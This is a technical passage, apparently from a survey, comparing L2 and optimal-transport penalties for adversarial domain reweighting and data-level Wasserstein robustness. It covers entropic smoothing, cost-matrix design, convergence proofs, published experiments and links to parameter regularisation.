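Here λ is in the same units as the loss. It is the loss gap at which the adversary starts to move weight. In the example, the adversary moves the weight off A and C when λ is below 3, and off B when λ is below 2.

At λ = 2.5 the weights are (0, 0.25, 0, 0.75), the same as under the L2 penalty at λ = 4. The penalised worst case is 2.25, the same as with the distance cost at λ = 0.5, although B and D have swapped weights. D now gains the most weight, and its distance from the other domains no longer limits how much it receives.

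The L2 adversary can shift part of A's weight, while the total-variation adversary moves all of it or none, except at a tie. But both penalties ignore the hospitals' positions. With distance as the transport cost and λ = 0.5, moving D from position 10 to position 3 would bring it close enough for the adversary to shift all the weight there, raising the penalised worst case from 2.25 to 3.25.

The geometry therefore comes entirely from the cost matrix M. A penalty called "Wasserstein" doesn't necessarily treat similar domains as similar, so one has to check M.

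In *TPO*, for example, Jian and Yang (2026) adapt a language model to human preferences with a method that includes an adversary reweighting groups of examples. They describe the constraint on the group weights as a Wasserstein ball, but they set the cost of every move between groups to 1 because the groups "have no natural geometry", and note that this gives total variation.

That is a sensible choice when nothing is known about the groups except their names. But in one of their experiments, the six groups came from K-means clustering of prompt and response embeddings (numerical vectors that represent text). K-means gives every cluster a centre, so distances between the groups were available. The experiment didn't use those distances, so we don't know whether they would have improved the results.

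Jian and Yang also use a hard limit on the distance instead of a penalty, which softens the jumps. With total variation and a radius ρ, the adversary moves at most ρ of weight, starting with the lowest-loss groups, and can stop partway through a group. For a general cost, the duality result they quote for Wasserstein problems gives the worst case within radius ρ as

min over λ ≥ 0: λρ + Σⱼ qⱼ maxᵢ (Lᵢ − λMⱼᵢ).

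In the hospital example with distance as the cost and a radius of 1, moving A's and C's weight to B uses 0.5 of the radius. The best use of the rest is to send some of C's weight to D instead of B, which uses an extra 7 per unit of weight and raises the loss by 2 per unit. The remaining 0.5 is enough to redirect about 0.07 of weight, giving final weights of (0, 0.68, 0, 0.32) and a loss of 2.64. Every radius between 0.5 and 2.25 corresponds to the same penalty strength, λ = 2/7, and the penalised adversary skips all the mixtures in between.

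### Smoothing the best response

Entropic smoothing removes the jumps without replacing the penalty with a hard limit. It subtracts γ times the entropy of the transport plan, −Σ P log P, from the transport cost. Entropy is higher for plans that spread the weight more evenly, so the subtraction lowers the penalty more for plans that split each domain's weight among several destinations.

The problem still separates by starting domain, because the entropy is a sum over the entries of the plan. Cuturi and Peyré derive a closed form for the solution, which in the notation used here is

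pᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼ × exp((Lᵢ − λMⱼᵢ)/(λγ)) / Σₖ exp((Lₖ − λMⱼₖ)/(λγ)).

The fraction is a *softmax*, which exponentiates a list of scores, here the discounted losses from before, and rescales them to sum to one. The adversary now spreads j's weight across all destinations, with most going to those that score highest, instead of moving it all to the best one. The product λγ acts as a temperature, and as it approaches zero, the weight again concentrates on the single best destination.

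For the four hospitals with distance as the cost and λ = 0.5, smoothing changes the weights as follows.

| γ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Mild smoothing barely changes the pattern, but A and C keep a little weight and so stay in training. At γ = 2, D also receives some weight from the other hospitals, just over half of it from C.

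With an ordinary penalty, a very large λ returns the weights to the prior. The smoothed penalty does not do this if γ stays fixed, because its entropy term favors spreading regardless of the losses. For example, if the prior weights are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and γ is 2, the weights settle at about (0.40, 0.29, 0.21, 0.10) as λ grows. The adversary then has no influence, yet A's weight is little more than half its prior value.

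One remedy is to keep λγ constant by shrinking γ as λ grows. Another is to use the *Sinkhorn divergence*, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020) describe in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*. It takes the smoothed distance between two distributions and subtracts half of each one's smoothed distance to itself, so identical distributions are at distance zero. But this correction depends on p, so the best response no longer separates by starting domain and the simple softmax formula no longer applies.

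### Why smoothing adds curvature

The unsmoothed penalty produces jumps because it is linear in places. Moving 0.1 of A's weight to B adds 0.1λ to the penalty, and moving another 0.1 adds the same amount. The gain in loss is also linear, so if the first bit of weight is worth moving, the rest is too. The L2 penalty avoids this because each further unit of weight moved adds more to the penalty than the last.

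Enough curvature is formally called *strong convexity*. A function is strongly convex with constant c if it lies above each of its tangents by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. The L2 penalty is strongly convex with constant λ, while the unsmoothed OT penalty is convex but has constant zero.

For the smoothed penalty, Cuturi and Peyré bound how steeply the best-response weights change with the losses (divided by λ). The derivative is 1/γ times a diagonal matrix of the weights, minus another matrix that can only reduce the response. No weight exceeds 1, so the response is never steeper than 1/γ. By a standard duality result, the penalty is therefore strongly convex with constant γ, and multiplying it by its strength λ makes the constant λγ.

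If the vector of losses changes by a Euclidean distance δ, the smoothed OT weights change by at most δ/(λγ), compared with δ/λ under L2. The bound does not involve M, so it holds for every cost matrix. As the smoothing parameter γ goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity and the jumps in the weights return.

In *Decentralized Convex Optimization on Time-Varying Networks with Application to Wasserstein Barycenters*, Yufereva, Persiianov and colleagues (2022) rely on the same property for a different problem, in which a network of devices, each with its own distribution, must agree on an average distribution. They add the entropy because the plain OT distance is not strongly convex.

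The entropy-smoothed OT penalty is strongly convex, which fills a gap in the theory of OT-penalised domain weights. Qian and colleagues include an entropy term in the OT penalty they test, but they describe the penalty only as convex. They prove their faster convergence rate only for L2, on the grounds that L2 is strongly convex.

Their proof doesn't carry over unchanged. It assumes that the gradient the adversary follows stays bounded, but the gradient of the smoothed penalty grows without limit as a weight approaches zero. Keeping every weight above a small floor would restore the assumption. Alternatively, using the closed-form best response would avoid the need to follow that gradient.

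### Where the cost matrix can come from

In the toy example, M comes from metadata, a single number for each scanner. Real metadata usually has several fields, such as the scanner's manufacturer, the country and the patients' ages, and someone has to decide how much a difference in manufacturer counts compared with a ten-year difference in age. This is a judgement about which changes are plausible in deployment. It has the advantage that others can inspect it, and people who know the hospitals can correct it.

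M needn't be symmetric. If patients are likely to move from small clinics to large hospitals but not the other way, the cost can be lower in that direction, and the derivation of the best response still holds.

Without useful metadata, one can compute distances between domains from the data. The simplest method is to run every example through a trained network, average the feature vectors in each domain, and measure the distance between the averages. This ignores any difference between domains beyond their means. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi face the same choice when comparing classes of examples, and they think the mean alone is probably too simple for real datasets.

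An OT distance between the domains' data captures more than the distance between their averages. It requires two levels of transport, one between data points to compute M and another between domains to compute the penalty. For Gaussian distributions, the transport between data points has a closed form. In one dimension, the squared Wasserstein distance with squared ground cost is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If two hospitals' scans have the same average brightness but standard deviations of 1 and 3, the distance between their averages is 0, while the Wasserstein distance is 2. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that fitting Gaussians to real data captures only the first two moments, so the comparison may be inaccurate.

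Labels are harder to handle than features. *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to choosing a cost between feature-label pairs. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi add the distance between features to a distance between labels, and represent each label by the distribution of features that carry it. In one of their illustrations, one pair of datasets is much closer than another when only features are compared, but farther apart when labels are included.

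Their distance suits datasets with unrelated labels, as they intended, but it can mislead when all domains share one label set. Suppose two hospitals have identical scans, but one records disease as 1 and the other records it as 0. Label 1 at the first hospital has the same distribution of scans as label 0 at the second, so the distance between the datasets is zero, even though a single model serving both hospitals would face opposite labels for the same scans. When labels mean the same thing everywhere, adding a direct cost for changing the label would make the distance positive.

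Delon and Desolneux (2019), in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models*, relate transport between domains to transport between data points. They study mixtures of Gaussians, in which the components play the role of domains. Transporting the mixture weights, with the squared Wasserstein distance between components as the transport cost, gives a distance that is never smaller than the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the two mixtures. The same holds for any domains, because a plan for moving weight between domains also gives a plan for moving the data points, though not necessarily the one with the lowest transport cost.

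The gap can be large when domains overlap. Suppose there are three clinics, and the third draws half its patients from the first clinic's population and half from the second's. Moving all the weight from an even mix of the first two clinics to the third doesn't change the distribution of patients. The domain-level penalty for the move is still positive, because the third clinic differs from each of the other two.

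The prior weights and the adversary's weights may also belong to different sets of domains, with no known transport cost between them. For this case, *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) replaces the Wasserstein distance with the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*, which needs only the distances within each set and is computed by finding the matching that best preserves them. For example, a policymaker might know a population's social network but not the network through which a disease spreads.

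This doesn't help with groups that have no geometry, since the method still needs distances within each set, and its behavior depends on them. The paper shows that if outcomes are at distance 1 within a group and distance 2 across groups, the method reduces to Group DRO when the radius is zero and the groups are equal in size. If all distances are 1, the group structure disappears, and the adversary can pick any outcomes, up to a fixed number.

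### What a wrong cost matrix does

The simplest error is to set λ without accounting for the scale of M. Without smoothing, the best response depends on λ and M only through their product, so measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres has the same effect as multiplying λ by 100. Dividing M by its average off-diagonal entry makes values of λ easier to compare across datasets.

Errors in individual distances are more serious, and their effect depends on whether the distance is too small or too large. If M puts a hard domain too close to the others, the penalty for moving weight to it is too small. In the example, recording D's position as 3 instead of 10 sends all the weight to D. If the distance between two domains is recorded as zero, the penalty doesn't limit how much weight the adversary moves between them. If M puts a hard domain too far away, that domain keeps its prior weight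 but gains none from the others. With D recorded at position 100, no other hospital's weight moves to D until λ falls to about 0.02.

The second error is harder to notice because the training run looks stable, and it is more likely to hurt a group that is already unusual. A hospital whose population differs from the others will tend to be remote in any feature space, so the OT penalty treats its high loss as an unlikely scenario. If that hospital's patients are certain to be part of the deployment, raising its prior weight protects them better than changing M.

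A domain's distance from the others also doesn't show whether its data is bad. If B's loss were high because its scans were mislabelled, weight would still move to it from A and C because B is central. A distance based only on features can't detect mislabelling. The penalty only limits how far weight moves, so it can't otherwise distinguish a hard domain from a corrupted one.

If no entry of M is wrong by more than e, each discounted loss is wrong by at most λe, and so is the penalised worst case. Without smoothing, however, a small error in M can change the weights a lot. At λ = 0.28, just below the threshold of 2/7, moving D from position 10 to 10.2 sends C's weight, a quarter of the total, to B instead of D, while the penalised worst case changes by only 0.01. Smoothing is therefore useful when M is estimated as well as when losses are noisy.

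Even with a perfect M, the adversary can only choose mixtures of the existing domains. Dey and Mehrotra (2026), in *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set*, tested this kind of adversary on energy allocation for an electric-vehicle charging station. They modelled the uncertainty as a mixture of Gaussians, computed the squared Wasserstein distances between the components in advance, and used them as the cost matrix for a hard limit on the mixture weights. The schedule had to meet a service requirement with 95%, 97% or 99% probability.

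| Target | Reweighting the components only | Also letting means shift by up to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.8–94.9% | 95.9–97.7% |
| 97% | 94.1–95.3% | 96.8–98.5% |
| 99% | 95.6–96.0% | 98.1–99.2% |

The ranges cover different radii and other settings, and the second adversary could also change the components' covariances. Reweighting alone missed the target every time, and increasing the radius from 5 to 10 did not change the results. This would be expected if the adversary had run out of useful mixtures, but those runs also reached their 24-hour time limit and may not have found the optimum. When the components could also change, the schedule met all three targets at a radius of 0.01. Across the radii tested, this raised the objective being minimised by 2.4% to 5%.

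## The direct experimental comparison of the two penalties

Qian and colleagues ran what seems to be the only experiment that applies an L2 penalty and an OT penalty to the same domain weights within the same training algorithm. They posted the work in 2018 and presented it at AAAI in 2019. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its networks are small by current standards and they reported no accuracy for the OT penalty.

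The problem came from cloud computing, where a provider may use a single digit-recognition model for all its customers, some of whom send handwritten forms and others photographs of house numbers. The paper's stated reason for using OT is that KL has trouble with zero prior weights, but this is not an argument against L2.

### One algorithm for both penalties

The OT version uses the same training loop as the L2 version, except for the gradient of the penalty. Both take a projected gradient step on the domain weights after each model update.

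To get that gradient for OT, the algorithm has to solve the smoothed transport problem between the current weights and the prior. It uses *Sinkhorn's algorithm*, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the transport table until both have the right sums. The solution also gives a price for each domain, which is how fast the transport cost would rise if that domain's weight rose slightly. These prices are the gradient. (Anyone reimplementing this should check the sign. The appendix gives the gradient as α, but differentiating the printed objective gives −α, and the wrong sign would push the weights away from the prior.)

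With a step size of 1/(λt), the first L2 step moves the weights to the best response to a single mini-batch. Qian and colleagues therefore also propose 1/(λ(t + c)), with c > 0. If the weights start at the prior and none reaches zero, this has the same effect as starting with c extra steps in which every domain has the same loss. In their worked example, with a million steps, a gradient bound of 100 and λ = 1, the best c is about 4,975. This choice lowers the bound on how much the adversary loses in total by not knowing the best fixed weights in advance, from about 74,000 to 36,500.

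### Convergence rates

Because the loss of a deep network is not convex, the theory bounds the average squared size of the gradient over T steps rather than guaranteeing that training finds the best model. This average is small when the model is close to a point where small changes to its parameters no longer reduce the loss.

When the penalty is convex but not strongly convex, the bound shrinks as T^(−1/3). Large adversary steps keep changing the objective the model is trained to minimise, but small steps slow the adversary's search for bad weights. In the proof, the best compromise is an adversary step size proportional to T^(−2/3) and a model step size proportional to T^(−1/3).

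With the L2 penalty, the adversary can shrink its steps as 1/(λt) and still keep up with the model. These steps add up to only about (log T)/λ over the run, so they disturb the model less. The model's bound then shrinks as √((log T)/T) and the adversary's as (log T)/T. Reducing the model's bound tenfold takes somewhat more than a hundred times as many steps with L2, compared with a thousand times in the convex case.

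The L2 theorem seems to have λ in the wrong place. As printed, its leading term grows with √λ, but substituting the stated step sizes into the proof gives 1/√λ. The corrected version is also more plausible, because a weaker penalty has less curvature and should give a weaker guarantee.

Qian and colleagues remark that a similar analysis would work for other strongly convex penalties, which include smoothed OT. The remaining obstacle is that the proof needs a bounded gradient, which smoothed OT has only if every weight stays above a floor.

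*Data-driven regularization of Wasserstein barycenters with an application to multivariate density registration* (Bigot, Cazelles and Papadakis, 2018) gives a bound on the gradient that includes the term −γ log ρ, where γ is the smoothing strength and ρ is the floor. The floor can be very low because this term grows slowly as ρ falls. Reducing ρ from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the term, from 6.9γ to 13.8γ.

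*Decentralized Algorithms for Wasserstein Barycenters* (Dvinskikh, 2021) comes close to the adversary's half of the result. Its algorithm looks for the weights with the smallest expected smoothed OT distance to randomly drawn distributions, using Sinkhorn gradients, steps of 1/(γt) and projection. The error has one term that shrinks as log T/T and another that comes from the inaccuracy of the gradients. However, the algorithm projects onto all valid weights, including those with zeros, where the gradient is infinite. Qian and colleagues' algorithm has the same flaw when it uses OT.

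Projecting onto weights above the floor would fix this. The L2 proof should then apply with λγ in place of λ, provided the Sinkhorn solutions are accurate enough. Smoothed OT should therefore have the faster rate too, although the guarantee weakens as γ shrinks.

Qian and colleagues also analyse an adversary that moves to nearly its best response at every step, and give a rate of 1/√T for the model. Their proof assumes that the worst-case loss is a smooth function of the model's parameters. Without a penalty it isn't, because it has a kink wherever the hardest domain changes. A strongly convex penalty removes the kink, so the argument should work for L2 and for smoothed OT. But the adversary needs accurate losses for all the domains, which can mean a pass through all the data at every step.

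### Pets and digits

The pets task has 24 classes of cats and dogs and two domains. One domain comes from ImageNet, with about 1,200 training images per class, and the other from the VGG pets collection, with 100. Qian and colleagues added flipped and rotated copies of the VGG images until the domains were about the same size. They then fine-tuned ResNet18, an 18-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, with equal prior weights.

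The digits task combines MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten training images, with SVHN, which has 604,388 images of house numbers. The model trained on this task was AlexNet, an older and simpler network. The table gives test accuracy in each domain.

| Training | ImageNet pets | VGG pets | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet or MNIST only | 89.92% | 80.44% | 98.81% | 29.58% |
| VGG or SVHN only | 77.92% | 86.85% | 68.25% | 91.84% |
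| Both domains, even weights | 88.50% | 89.85% | 98.74% | 91.33% |
| Both domains, L2 penalty | 89.42% | 89.35% | 98.13% | 92.14% |

The L2-penalised adversary raised worst-domain accuracy from 88.50% to 89.35% on pets and from 91.33% to 92.14% on digits. The easier domain lost some accuracy in both tasks. Most of the benefit over training on one domain comes from including the other domain, which equal weighting already does.

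The comparison has no repeat runs or error bars. The ImageNet accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 1,200 images, in which case the gain would be 11 images. The SVHN gain is about 211 images out of 26,032, which is too large to attribute to the choice of test images but could still partly reflect variation between training runs. On pets, an older robust method that recomputes the weights every 100 steps scored 88.92% and 89.99% on the two domains. Its worst-domain accuracy is lower than L2's, but it beat equal weights on both domains.

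The OT penalty doesn't appear in these results. Qian and colleagues show it only in plots of the loss gap between the two pets domains, the difference between their weights, and running time. For both penalties, they report that a smaller λ gives a smaller loss gap, and that λ controls how far the weights drift. OT took almost the same time as even weighting, but its transport table was only two by two. They don't state the ground cost or the amount of smoothing, so nobody can reproduce the OT runs exactly.

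### Why two domains can't separate the penalties

With two domains, the adversary chooses only the amount s that it adds to one domain's weight and takes from the other's. The L2 penalty is (λ/2)(s² + s²) = λs², and the unsmoothed OT penalty is λM|s|, where M is the distance between the domains. Doubling M has the same effect as doubling λ, so once λ has been tuned, it makes no difference whether the domains are nearly identical or have nothing in common.

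Under L2, the weight moves in proportion to the loss gap, while under unsmoothed OT it doesn't move until the gap exceeds λM. But Qian and colleagues smoothed the OT penalty, and smoothing can remove most of this difference. For example, with equal prior weights, an OT penalty with M, γ and λ all equal to 1 gives the same best-response weights as an L2 penalty with λ = 2.54, to within 0.001, for every loss gap up to 0.5. On pets, the gap in training loss was 0.12 with even weights, which is within that range. Their settings may have been quite different, but a close match between the two sets of plots would not be surprising.

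A more basic limit is that, with two domains, L2 and OT yield models from the same one-parameter family. When training converges, the model minimises the weighted loss for whatever weights the adversary has reached, regardless of the penalty. With two domains, a single number between 0 and 1 determines those weights, and changing λ moves that number under either penalty. For a deep network, the two families match only approximately, because the path of training matters too. With three domains, the possible weights form a triangle, and the penalties can follow different paths through it as λ falls.

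Qian and colleagues ran a test with four domains, but only with L2. The domains were copies of the ImageNet pets with random noise added to the pixels, with standard deviations of 0, 4, 8 and 12 in one version and 0, 10, 20 and 30 in another. Compared with even weights, L2 lowered the worst domain's training loss and left the best domain's almost unchanged. The noise levels put the domains on a line, so this would have been a natural place to try OT.

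### Later experiments with one of the penalties

Jian and Yang include a version of their preference-training method that only reweights groups, under a limit on total variation. When the mix of groups changed at test time, worst-group accuracy on a half-billion-parameter model was 76.15% with standard training and 76.76% with this version. On a one-billion-parameter model, it was 83.44% with standard training and 83.39% with this version. They didn't test an L2 penalty, and they set every transport cost between different groups to 1, so the method couldn't treat some groups as closer together than others.

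Qiao and Peng (2023), in *Topology-aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, use an L2 penalty but encode the geometry in the prior weights. They build a graph of the domains, either from known neighbours or from an approximate OT distance between their data. A domain that lies on many of the shortest paths through the graph gets a larger prior weight.

In one test, Qiao and Peng used a model to predict six months of temperatures from the previous six. Each US state was a domain, and they trained on 24 northern states and tested on 24 southern ones.

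| Training | Mean squared error in the southern states |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.426 |
| Group DRO, no penalty | 1.356 |
| Weights fixed at the graph-based prior | 1.829 |
| L2 penalty around the graph-based prior | 1.129 |

The penalised version corresponds to Group DRO when λ is zero and to the fixed weights when λ is very large, and it beat both. There is no run with an L2 penalty around equal prior weights, so one can't tell how much of the gain comes from the geometry and how much from restraining the adversary at all. A geometric prior also differs from an OT penalty. It changes where the adversary starts, but the L2 penalty on each change in weight still ignores which state the weight came from.

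### A test that could separate them

The easiest useful experiment would be to rerun the noisy-pets test with OT, using the difference in noise as the ground cost. Suppose the losses at noise levels 0, 10, 20 and 30 are 0.1, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.8 (invented numbers), with equal prior weights. An L2 penalty with λ = 1.85 and an unsmoothed OT penalty with λ = 0.04 both raise the weight of the noisiest domain to 0.5, but they differ in how much weight they take from each of the other domains.

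| Penalty | Noise 0 | Noise 10 | Noise 20 | Noise 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, λ = 1.85 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| OT, λ = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

The L2 adversary takes the most weight from the clean images, because they have the lowest loss. The OT adversary takes weight only from noise level 20, because it is the closest to level 30. The models would therefore train on different data even though both adversaries put half the weight on the hardest domain.

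Noise levels at equal intervals are still a weak test of geometry. A stronger test needs unequal distances, with one hard domain close to the others and another far away, as in the four-hospital example. The US temperature data would suit this well, with the number of state borders between two states as the ground cost. The experimenters should fix that cost before seeing any results, so that they can't adjust it until OT performs better.

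The strengths of the two penalties also have to be matched, because λ has different units under each. One way is to tune each λ so that the adversaries move the same total amount of weight, averaged over training. In the hospital example, L2 at λ = 4 and distance-based OT at λ = 0.5 are matched, since both move half the weight. Repeating the comparison at several amounts would be better still, since one penalty may do better for small shifts and the other for large ones.

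Worst-domain accuracy shouldn't be the only measure. If the hardest domain is remote, OT is designed to move little weight there, so this measure is almost bound to favour L2. The models should also be tested on mixtures that shift towards nearby domains and on new domains close to the training ones. OT would probably do better on these tests, and L2 on mixtures dominated by the remote domain.

Two controls would show whether any advantage of OT comes from the distances. One is OT with every cost set to 1. The other keeps the real distances but shuffles the domain labels. If the true distances do no better than the shuffled ones over several training runs, the advantage doesn't come from geometry. The smoothing should be the same in all the OT runs, because smoothing alone changes the weights. An L2 run with equal prior weights would supply the baseline missing from the temperature study.

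## Optimal-transport penalties on the data distribution

A data-level adversary changes the examples themselves instead of the mix of domains, for instance by brightening a scan or altering a blood-test result, and an OT penalty charges it for how far each example moves. With the model fixed, it maximises

E_Q[ℓ(z)] − λ OT(P, Q).

Here ℓ(z) is the model's loss at the data point z. P is the training distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each of the examples z₁, …, zₙ. Q is the adversary's distribution, which can be any distribution over possible data points, so the adversary is no longer limited to choosing K weights. The solution still has the same form as before, with examples in place of domains.

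### One search per example

The penalised worst case is

(1/n) Σᵢ max over z of (ℓ(z) − λ c(z, zᵢ)),

where c(z, zᵢ) is the ground cost of moving example i to z. For each example, the adversary looks for the point where the loss, minus the cost of getting there, is highest.

The proof follows the one for domain weights. The adversary again chooses the transport plan and Q together. The next step is to split the plan into one distribution for each example, which describes where that example's probability goes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, do this using the law of total probability. Nothing ties these n distributions together, because Q doesn't have to have any particular shape, so the adversary can choose each one separately. Finally, each distribution only matters through the average of ℓ(z) − λc(z,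 zᵢ) under it. An average can't exceed the largest value, so it is optimal to send all of the example's probability to the best point. (If no best point exists, the adversary can get as close to the upper limit as it likes.)

A hard limit ρ on the OT cost makes the problem harder, because all the examples then share one budget. The worst case becomes

min over λ ≥ 0: λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of (ℓ(z) − λ c(z, zᵢ)).

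Every λ gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. If Q stays within the budget, λ times the unused budget is not negative, so adding it to the expected loss can't give a smaller value. *Strong duality* is the claim that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst case. It replaces a search over all distributions with n searches over data points and a minimisation over λ.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved strong duality when the ground cost is a plain distance and the loss is the maximum of several concave functions. Two papers then removed most of these restrictions within days of each other. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, allow very general costs and data points that are whole random paths. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, allow any metric raised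 to a power of at least one. Blanchet and Murthy point out that Gao and Kleywegt's proof seems to assume a locally compact space. Ordinary feature vectors satisfy this assumption, so the restriction rarely matters in machine learning. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extended the duality to several transport costs with separate budgets, so an adversary could have one budget for changes in brightness and another for rotation.

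Gao and Kleywegt also describe the form of the worst case under a hard limit, when one exists. Each example moves to a single point, except that at most one may split its probability between two points. The hospital example followed this pattern, since the last of the radius redirected only part of C's weight.

### Two losses on a line

Suppose each data point is a number and the ground cost is the squared distance. If the loss is 2x, moving a point up by d raises its loss by 2d and incurs a penalty of λd². At λ = 1, the difference 2d − d² is largest at d = 1, so every point moves up by 1. Its loss rises by 2 and the penalty is 1, so the penalised worst case is 1 above the average loss. For a loss with slope a, each point moves by a/(2λ) and the penalised worst case is a²/(4λ) above the average loss. The penalty equals half of the increase in loss, as it did under the L2 penalty on domain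 weights.

If the loss is x², the adversary moves a point from x to the y that maximises

y² − λ(y − x)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives y = λx/(λ − 1), and substituting this back gives a penalised worst case of

λ/(λ − 1) × x².

At λ = 2, a point at 3 moves to 6. Its loss rises from 9 to 36 and the penalty is 18, so the penalized loss is 18, twice the original loss. Points farther from zero move farther because the loss is steeper there, and a point at zero stays where it is.

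The formula holds only when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the y² terms cancel, leaving 2xy − x², which is unbounded in y for any nonzero x. Below 1, the worst case is infinite even for a point at zero, because far from the data the loss grows faster than the penalty and the adversary always gains by moving the point farther. Gao and Kleywegt call the limiting ratio of loss to transport cost the *growth rate*. The growth rate is 1 in this example, and the penalised worst case is infinite whenever λ is below the growth rate.

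A hard limit avoids this problem. If m is the average of x² over the training data, minimising λρ + mλ/(λ − 1) over λ > 1 gives a worst case of (√m + √ρ)², which is finite for every budget ρ. The minimum is at λ = 1 + √(m/ρ), so every positive budget matches a penalty strength greater than 1, which leaves strengths of 1 or less without a matching budget.

With plain distance as the ground cost, even a hard limit on transport doesn't keep the worst case finite for this loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which all the data is at zero and the budget is ε. Moving a fraction ε/r of the probability to distance r uses exactly the budget and raises the average of x² to εr, so the adversary can make the average arbitrarily large by moving less probability farther. For this reason, *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes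 Wasserstein distances of order below 2 when the loss is squared error. Real data often has bounds, such as the range of pixel values, which keep the worst case finite. But if λ is too small, the adversary may push examples all the way to those bounds.

### What the penalty constrains

The adversary gains only where moving an example changes its loss, so the learner can defend against it by making the loss less sensitive to the inputs. Kuhn and colleagues show in their tutorial that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, two distributions at a first-order Wasserstein distance of ε have average losses that differ by at most Lε. Under a penalty with plain distance as the cost, the adversary therefore gains nothing by moving the data when λ is at least L. With domain weights, the same condition kept the adversary at the prior.

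In classification, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Blanchet and Murthy's formula for worst-case probabilities implies that a correctly classified example contributes max(1 − λc, 0), where c is the cost of moving it to the nearest point that the model gets wrong. With squared distance and λ = 4, the adversary moves only the examples within 0.5 of a misclassified point. An example 0.1 away contributes 0.96, and one 0.4 away contributes 0.36. The learner can reduce these contributions by keeping its decision boundary away from the training data.

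The L2 penalty on domain weights instead constrains the spread of the domain losses. If a model has a loss of 2.2 at every hospital, the L2 adversary can't raise its average loss by reweighting the hospitals, but a data-level adversary might still raise it a lot if small changes to a scan change the model's diagnosis.

In Mohri and colleagues' example with identical inputs, the prediction doesn't depend on the input, so a data-level adversary that can't change labels has no effect. An adversary that reweights the domains can still exploit the difference between the domains' losses.

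### When the penalty is a norm on the parameters

In a linear model, the prediction is equally sensitive to its inputs everywhere, and the sensitivity depends only on the coefficients β. Suppose the model predicts y by βᵀx, the loss is squared error, and changing a label costs infinitely much. If the adversary moves the features by a distance t, the prediction changes by at most t‖β‖. Which norm this is depends on how the ground cost measures distance:

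- With Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean norm ‖β‖₂.
- If the distance is the largest change in any one feature, the adversary can shift every feature by t for the price of one. The norm is then the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖β‖₁.

For β = (3, 4), the norms are 5 and 7.

With the square of that distance as the cost, the prediction error takes the place of x in the example above. The penalised worst case is the mean squared error times λ/(λ − ‖β‖²), as long as λ exceeds ‖β‖². Under a hard limit of δ, it is

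(√MSE + √δ ‖β‖)²,

where MSE is the mean squared error. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, prove this result. If the root-mean-squared error is 2, β is (3, 4) and δ is 0.01, the worst case is 6.25 with ‖β‖₂ and 7.29 with ‖β‖₁, compared with an ordinary mean squared error of 4. Using ‖β‖₁ gives the *square-root lasso*, which minimises the root-mean-squared error plus a multiple of ‖β‖₁ and can set some coefficients to exactly zero. The earlier result from Namkoong and colleagues had the norm of (θ, −1) instead, because their adversary can move the labels too.

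For logistic regression, the equivalence is exact only when the transport cost is distance, not squared distance. Blanchet and colleagues show that the worst-case expected loss within a radius δ is then the average loss plus δ‖β‖, the usual form of regularised logistic regression. The same holds for support vector machines.

A transport penalty with a fixed λ does not add the term δ‖β‖ to the loss. The proof in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) shows that, for logistic loss, the adversary gains nothing if λ is at least ‖β‖ and infinitely much if λ is smaller. The penalty therefore caps the norm of the coefficients at λ and has no effect below the cap. Under a hard limit δ, the solution to the dual problem is the smallest λ that keeps the worst case finite, which is ‖β‖, so the term λδ becomes δ‖β‖. For convex losses such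 as this one, capping the norm and penalizing it give the same range of models as λ and δ vary.

These results also depend on the transport cost of changing a label. Gao and colleagues consider regression with absolute error, where labels and features have the same transport cost per unit. The extra term is the radius times max(‖β‖, 1). When ‖β‖ is below 1, the adversary does best by changing only the labels, and the extra term is constant, so shrinking the coefficients further does not reduce it. In classification, the equivalence does not hold if labels can change.

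With Euclidean distance, the result is an L2 norm on the model's parameters. Like weight decay, this norm is separate from the L2 penalty on domain weights. If there is only one domain, the penalty on domain weights is always zero, but the norm still applies in the same way.

### When it only approximates a gradient penalty

In a neural network, the sensitivity to the inputs varies from one example to the next. If the adversary can only make small moves, the loss near each example is roughly linear, with a slope equal to the length of its gradient with respect to the data. The calculation for a linear loss then applies to each example separately. With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, the penalty adds roughly

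(1/4λ) × the average of ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ)‖².

The loss x² shows how good this approximation is. Its gradient is 2x, so the approximate worst case is (1 + 1/λ)x², while the exact worst case is (λ/(λ − 1))x².

| λ | Exact multiple of x² | Gradient approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.1 | 11.00 | 1.91 |
| 1 | Infinite | 2.00 |

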